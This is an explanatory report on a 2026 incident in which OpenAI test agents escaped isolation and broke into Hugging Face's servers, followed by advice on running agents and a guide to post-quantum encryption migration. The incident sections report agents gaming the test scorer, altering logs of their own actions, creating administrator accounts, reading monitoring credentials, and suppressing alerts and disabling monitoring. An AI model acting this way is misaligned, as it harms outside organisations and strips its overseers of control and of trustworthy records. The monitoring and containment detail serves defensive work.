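In July 2026 OpenAI was running the exploit test ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The models ran with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The isolation failed, and the models reached systems inside OpenAI and at other companies. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

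| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | An internal service fails, and OpenAI finds that agents had taken it over, repairs it and resumes testing |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into outside systems, including Hugging Face's servers from 11 July |
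| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had also accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to its own customers.

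OpenAI's agents also gained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Some of these secrets were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already learned to produce the test answers by cheating. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their answers look legitimate. They also had a large project to alter the logs of their own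 actions. The effort was useless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to pass.

The test itself was part of the problem. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. OpenAI also gave some of the agents far more computing power for reasoning than its customers can buy, and it had trained the research model to be persistent. Some agents declined to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data, but the rest continued.

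Large numbers of agents make rare behaviour likely. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting an unauthorised attack, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

One of these agents could pass its discoveries to hundreds of others, which probably made matters worse. Testing a single agent may therefore miss a risk that appears when an organisation runs a thousand.

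Other developers have reported smaller incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment, which left the models with internet access. Days later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in all four cases ran without cyber safeguards. Meta has reported a similar event.

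### How OpenAI missed the warnings

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and linking several of those alerts exposed the break-in. The attack took place mostly over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day.

OpenAI had much longer to react. An internal team saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, and staff correctly traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. But when an internal service failed a week after the alert, the leaders who handled the failure did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests.

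People at OpenAI had already noticed the behaviour, but the information did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. Better detection alone would therefore not have fixed the problem. OpenAI says some of the early signs should have led to a faster response.

OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to discover its role when it did. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity on its own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out. It would probably have done so eventually, since Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

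OpenAI's main safeguard against a repeat is a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had used such monitoring elsewhere but not on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the next failure may look different. OpenAI's models have also sometimes evaded its monitors when testers told them to try.

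### What OpenAI changed, and the cost

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. This was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were a response both to Hugging Face and to Astra's hacking ability, which had raised the same concerns.

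OpenAI's pause was limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a similar pause.

The longer-lasting changes are in how OpenAI runs its models:

- It puts code written by models in stronger isolation, with separate network controls inside and outside the isolated machine. If one layer fails, the other should still hold.
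- It removes shared services that might be vulnerable and reduces permanent access rights.
- It uses its own models to attack these barriers continuously and look for weaknesses.
- It monitors all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all other use of Astra with tools inside the company.

The monitoring works in stages to save money. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding a problem. If staff cannot then establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. In August the pause still depended on staff, although CyberScoop describes it as automatic. OpenAI was working on software that would end a test if nobody responded.

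OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it watches. With a fixed number of chips, every 100 units of computing then cover about 83 units of work and 17 of monitoring, so the company gets about a sixth less work done. This is a large loss for a developer that is short of chips, and a rival that skips the monitoring avoids it.

### Outside investigations and California's lawsuit

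For the independent investigation, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, when most of the attack took place. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and METR praised this access as an "excellent precedent". But the investigation therefore did not cover the missed warnings in May and June or the slow discovery afterwards, which outsiders know about mainly from OpenAI. Forlini also points out that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, which would help other developers judge whether their own tests could go wrong in the same way.

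Within days, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In August, 15 state attorneys general demanded more information, and Alabama opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The missed warnings support the view that it was foreseeable in the weeks just before it happened.

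One allegation is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts use the same definition, the public heard about at most a third of the incidents. The definitions may differ, because "loss of control" could include both a brief attempt to reach a blocked website and an attack on another company. No court has yet ruled on the evidence.

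OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the published reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support part of this reply, but it does not answer the allegation about the undisclosed incidents or explain why OpenAI let the tests continue after the alert in June.

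The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting this, but the problem is a reason to doubt that the changes made in August were enough.

California is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total up to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. Court orders dictating how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

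### Rules for running AI agents

Most organisations use agents with the developer's safeguards switched on, so they run a lower risk than OpenAI did in its tests. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software from its public products, attacks on surrounding systems were more than 100 times rarer in some cases. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, and they don't justify giving an agent more access than it needs.

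Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort referral letters. The agent needs to read one inbox and add patients to one waiting list, but not to create accounts, delete records or browse the internet. It should have its own account, because an agent that uses a doctor's account gets all of the doctor's permissions and makes it hard to tell from the logs which of them did what. The hospital should also check what the connected systems can reach. If the waiting-list program can open the payroll database, the agent may be able to reach it too.

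Credentials should expire quickly. If one leaks at a random moment, an outsider or a misbehaving agent can use it for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day credential and 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. Expiry is not enough if an agent can create new access for itself. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made, so any response plan should include a search for unfamiliar accounts.

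An agent should not be able to change the logs of its own actions or access the credentials for the monitoring software. The hospital can immediately send each log entry to a separate system where the agent's account has no rights and where even the administrators who run the agent cannot delete anything.

Several safeguards that share a weakness protect much less than they seem to. Suppose three controls each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if a single fault, such as a stolen administrator password, disables all of them 2% of the time, the combined failure rate is about 2.1%, or about 21 times as high. Removing the shared weakness is usually better than adding a fourth control.

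Someone must be able to stop the agent at any hour without asking permission. OpenAI's new rule helps because it makes staff justify continuing rather than stopping. The hospital can decide how cautious to be by comparing the cost of a pause with the cost of an intrusion. If an hour's pause costs $2,000 in staff time and an unauthorised intrusion would cost $500,000, the pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 0.4%. At that threshold, 249 of every 250 pauses would be false alarms. Staff will also hesitate less to stop the agent if the hospital's backup method for urgent referrals is ready.

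An organisation can stop an agent only if it knows where the agent is running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but six days later it found another version still in use. A hospital with agents from several suppliers should keep a list of them and practise switching them all off.

Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. The hospital should instruct its agent to report an unreadable letter instead of searching for the information elsewhere, and should cap the time and money it can spend on each task. If staff judge the agent only by how many letters it completes, they may overlook the shortcuts it takes.

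Finally, staff need to report even minor odd behaviour by the agent to someone who can act on it. A technician who sees the agent try a blocked website may reasonably treat it as a minor fault, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with the alert in June. The hospital could send every such report to one person who has the authority to suspend the agent and the technical knowledge to spot a pattern. That person should also check the agent's outgoing connections whenever a supplier or partner announces a break-in. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether it was a victim, it took three more days to learn that it was the source.

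## Preparing to replace weakened encryption

A hospital that patches every machine and monitors every agent can still lose its secrets if someone finds a weakness in the mathematics behind its encryption. Two announcements in the week of 30 November 2026 made this a practical problem for planners. Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics used in the newest encryption standards, which organisations are supposed to be moving to. Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption already in use, which those standards are meant to replace. The two discoveries are separate, though many people took them for the same one.

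### Public keys, quantum computers and the new standards

Two computers that share a secret key can scramble and unscramble messages quickly. Agreeing on that key is difficult when they have never been in contact and anyone may be listening. Public-key encryption solves this with pairs of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. Digital signatures use the keys the other way round. A software maker signs an update with its private key, and every customer's computer can check the signature with the public one.

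These methods depend on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In RSA, an older method that is still common, the easy direction is multiplication. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from a 600-digit product. Quantum computers, which use quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, should be able to recover them far faster, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that they could make RSA useless.

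Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break current encryption, and building one could take years, according to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. But the NSA said in its December advisory that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

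Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. The US standards agency, NIST, has chosen ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Navigating these grids is easy with the secret key and very hard without it.

Most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. ML-DSA is less common because signatures are less urgent. A future quantum computer could read a message recorded today, but a signature only has to resist forgery while people still rely on it. About 70% of UK internet traffic has post-quantum protection, according to Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's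 chief technology officer (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

### Anthropic's lattice papers

The four papers of 30 November contain results that unreleased Claude models helped to find. In the most important one, Anthropic proved that a large quantum computer could solve certain problems about structured lattices much faster than cryptographers had believed, if the lattices are big enough. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but may give an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit.

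The words "big enough" are why the standards survive. Cryptographers describe an attack by how fast its cost grows with the size of the problem, n. The cost of an exponential attack might be 2^n steps. Anthropic's attack is quasi-polynomial, which means that its cost grows roughly like

n^(c × log n)

where c is a constant for a given design. This grows far more slowly than 2^n, but it can start from a much higher level. The table uses an invented constant of 20 and logarithms to base 2.

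| Size n | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1280 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 | 2^2000 |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 | 2^2880 |
| 65,536 | 2^65536 | 2^5120 |

In this example, the new attack is worse than the old one until n reaches a few thousand. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 for every security level. Their stronger versions use more components of that size instead of larger ones, and the extra components increase the computation Anthropic's attack needs.

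*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The estimate may contain errors, because some of the panel's members had received the papers only two weeks before and they used AI models to help with it. But an error by a factor of a million would change 2^1000 only to about 2^980.

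NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's NCSC advised organisations to continue their migration on the existing timetable.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack in the near future, but nobody knows whether the improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic is less confident than before in the long-term security of structured lattices. CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and build on a theoretical result by OpenAI. These attacks are only slightly faster than exponential. Anthropic found no improved attack on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen their theoretical basis. CIRG wants NIST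 to standardise more methods with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

An earlier case shows how quickly confidence in a method can disappear. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. It also described a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use. Researchers had been able to test attacks on HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review, but it was withdrawn 17 hours after the public announcement. The newsletter qtonicquantum, in *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, points out that HAWK's designers had known of the attack since June, so they had weeks to check it. An organisation that learned of it from the news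 would not have had that time to prepare.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies judged that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat".

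Britain's NCSC responded the same day by calling for urgent action on the move to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December, Whitehouse confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and said it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice papers. He saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

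On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

The public still does not know:

- which methods have the weaknesses
- whether the discoveries make those methods somewhat weaker or break them completely
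- whether an attack would need a quantum computer
- whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, and when
- whether anyone else has found them

The official statements also differ slightly. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few targets, a possibility that Whitehouse's wording rules out. Outsiders cannot check either version. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, so everyone else has to work from fragments. According to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption but still advise businesses to move quickly.

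Organisations that know more about the discovery have responded differently. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in several years. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems earlier. The NCSC, which learned of the discovery through classified channels, has not changed its dates. The two companies are prime targets for foreign states and write much of their own software, so their schedule is a poor benchmark for a hospital. But it suggests that they think several more years is too long to wait to protect secrets like theirs.

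### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the migration takes, and z is the number of years until the encryption fails.

Suppose a hospital's referral letters must stay secret for 10 years, migrating to new encryption takes 4 years, and the old encryption fails after 12. The hospital sends its last letter under the old encryption at the end of year 4, so that letter must stay secret until the end of year 14. Anyone who recorded it can read it from the end of year 12, two years before the secrecy period ends.

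A letter sent today would be safe, because it stops being sensitive after 10 years. Only letters sent in the last two years of the migration would be at risk. If the hospital moved its referral letters to the new encryption within two years and left less sensitive data until later, no letters would be exposed.

Nobody knows the value of z, which is a reason to start early. The table shows the longest exposure of any letter for three possible values of z.

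| Years until the encryption fails | Start now | Start in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 years | 9 years |
| 12 | 2 years | 5 years |
| 20 | None | None |
| Average, if all three are equally likely | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |

A planner who used only the average value of z, 13.3 years, would calculate that the letters would be exposed for eight months if the hospital started immediately. The average exposure is actually four times as long, because the six spare years in the best case do not shorten the exposure in the worst. Starting early would mean spending some money sooner than necessary if the encryption lasts 20 years, but a hospital that starts late cannot make the letters secret again if the encryption lasts only eight.

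The undisclosed weaknesses make z harder to estimate because the public cannot tell how much they matter. Rapid progress in AI is another reason to distrust old estimates, and NIST considers re-evaluating them urgent.

The inequality treats failure as a single date, but a state may be able to carry out an attack years before a criminal can. If x is larger than z, some data sent today will become readable while it still needs to be secret, however fast the migration goes, so the hospital has to send less of it. For signatures, x is effectively zero, so the migration only has to finish before the method fails, but it can still take a long time. If a scanner with a 15-year life can check its updates only with an old signature method built into the hardware, y is 15 for that scanner.

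### Planning the migration

An organisation can start by listing where it uses encryption, which methods it uses, and who controls each one. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* suggests checking web servers, network appliances, software libraries, cloud services and certificates. The organisation can also check early which systems still depend on old versions of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. Only version 1.3 supports post-quantum cryptography, and earlier versions will not get it.

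The next step is to rank the data by how long it must stay secret. Subtracting that period from the date when the encryption might fail gives the last safe date to switch. The dates below count from December 2026, and the secrecy periods are only examples.

| Data | Must stay secret for | Last safe date if encryption fails in 12 years | In 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders | 1 year | December 2037 | December 2033 |
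| Payroll | 5 years | December 2033 | December 2029 |
| Referral letters | 10 years | December 2028 | Already past |
| Genetic records | 50 years | Already past | Already past |

If the date has passed, the hospital should move that data first, because every new record it sends under the old encryption adds to the loss.

Under the NCSC's timetable, organisations should finish their assessment and have an initial plan by 2028, complete the highest-priority work by 2031, and migrate everything by 2035. Whitehouse says these dates "aren't optional". But a hospital that took about four years and moved its referral letters at the start of 2031, as in the example above, would still have two years of exposure. If it left them until 2035, the exposure could be about seven years. The official dates are therefore better treated as outer limits for long-lived secrets. CyberScoop reports that the US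 government is due to formally deprecate older methods such as RSA by 2030.

The new methods may need replacing too, so the hospital should make them easy to change. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace cryptographic methods while keeping systems secure and running. The hospital can achieve this by using standard protocols that let communicating computers choose from several methods, and software libraries that can add or remove a method. The NCSC expects at least two changes, first to introduce the new methods and then to retire the old ones. A program with a single method built in would need rewriting for each change.

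Designing a system so that its encryption is easy to change shortens every later replacement. If a hospital's next change takes one year instead of four, letters that must stay secret for 10 years are safe as long as the current encryption lasts at least 11 years, instead of 14. The hospital can test this by switching methods on a trial server and timing the change.

Suppliers will do much of the work. The hospital should ask each one in writing when the services it uses will have post-quantum protection, and whether devices it buys now can support new encryption methods later. If a supplier has no date, the hospital should record that as a problem. The NCSC expects small businesses to get most of the change through ordinary updates, so the dental clinics may need to do little more than install them and ask about older equipment.

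Finally, the hospital can use a hybrid, which creates one key from two methods, so an attacker has to break both. Pairing RSA with ML-KEM protects against a mistake in the newer software or a weakness that ordinary computers can exploit. It would not help against an improved version of Anthropic's lattice attack, because that attack needs a large quantum computer, which could break RSA as well. Protecting against that attack would require a hybrid of two post-quantum methods that use different mathematics. CIRG encourages hybrids with different mathematical foundations, and recommends the highest security level that each application can support. Both choices reduce speed somewhat, and a hybrid also adds code that can go wrong.

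### Speed and the risk of mistakes

Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, advises organisations that already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is more likely to expose their data than the lattice attack is. This advice came out a day before the US announcement and does not apply to systems that still use older methods. CIRG warns that delaying the migration of those systems prolongs their reliance on encryption that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the lattice attack needs.

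A team can safely rush only some parts of the plan. Making the list, ranking the data and writing to suppliers cannot break anything, so they can start this month. Changing the encryption on a live system can cut off staff or leave a connection unprotected, so it needs a trial on a few machines and a tested way to undo the change. The team should also agree beforehand that nobody may restore a broken service by switching its encryption off.

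### The dispute over pausing the research

Some people argue for restricting cryptographic research by US AI companies. Johnson reports that Anthropic and OpenAI argued against this in their joint statement, which announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop those models from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography.

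Supporters of a pause can argue that the discoveries themselves are dangerous. A written attack can leak, and a thief who steals the model that found it may be able to use the model to find the attack again. Neither company is known to be secure against the most capable state hackers. Defenders also respond slowly. If a rival would have found the same weakness one year later, an organisation that needs four years to replace its encryption would be only about a quarter of the way through by then.

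The companies reply that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this work, and that companies have to test what a model can do before releasing it. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Cryptographers have always tested methods by trying to break them. The attack on HAWK shows the benefit, because it came before anyone depended on the method.

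I think the case for continuing this work is strongest for encryption methods that are not yet widely used, because finding a weakness can prevent a bad choice with little disruption. For methods already in use, early discovery helps only if it makes people migrate faster, and at present they have to migrate without knowing what is wrong. A pause at two companies would give people some extra time at best, since other developers would continue and general progress in mathematics would keep making models better at attacking encryption.

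Some restrictions would be less burdensome than a full pause. The companies could keep testing with small teams and strict security, and publish which encryption methods their models had failed to break and how hard they had tried. CIRG has asked for this information, which would help NIST choose alternatives to structured lattices. Publishing it would carry much less risk than publishing an attack.
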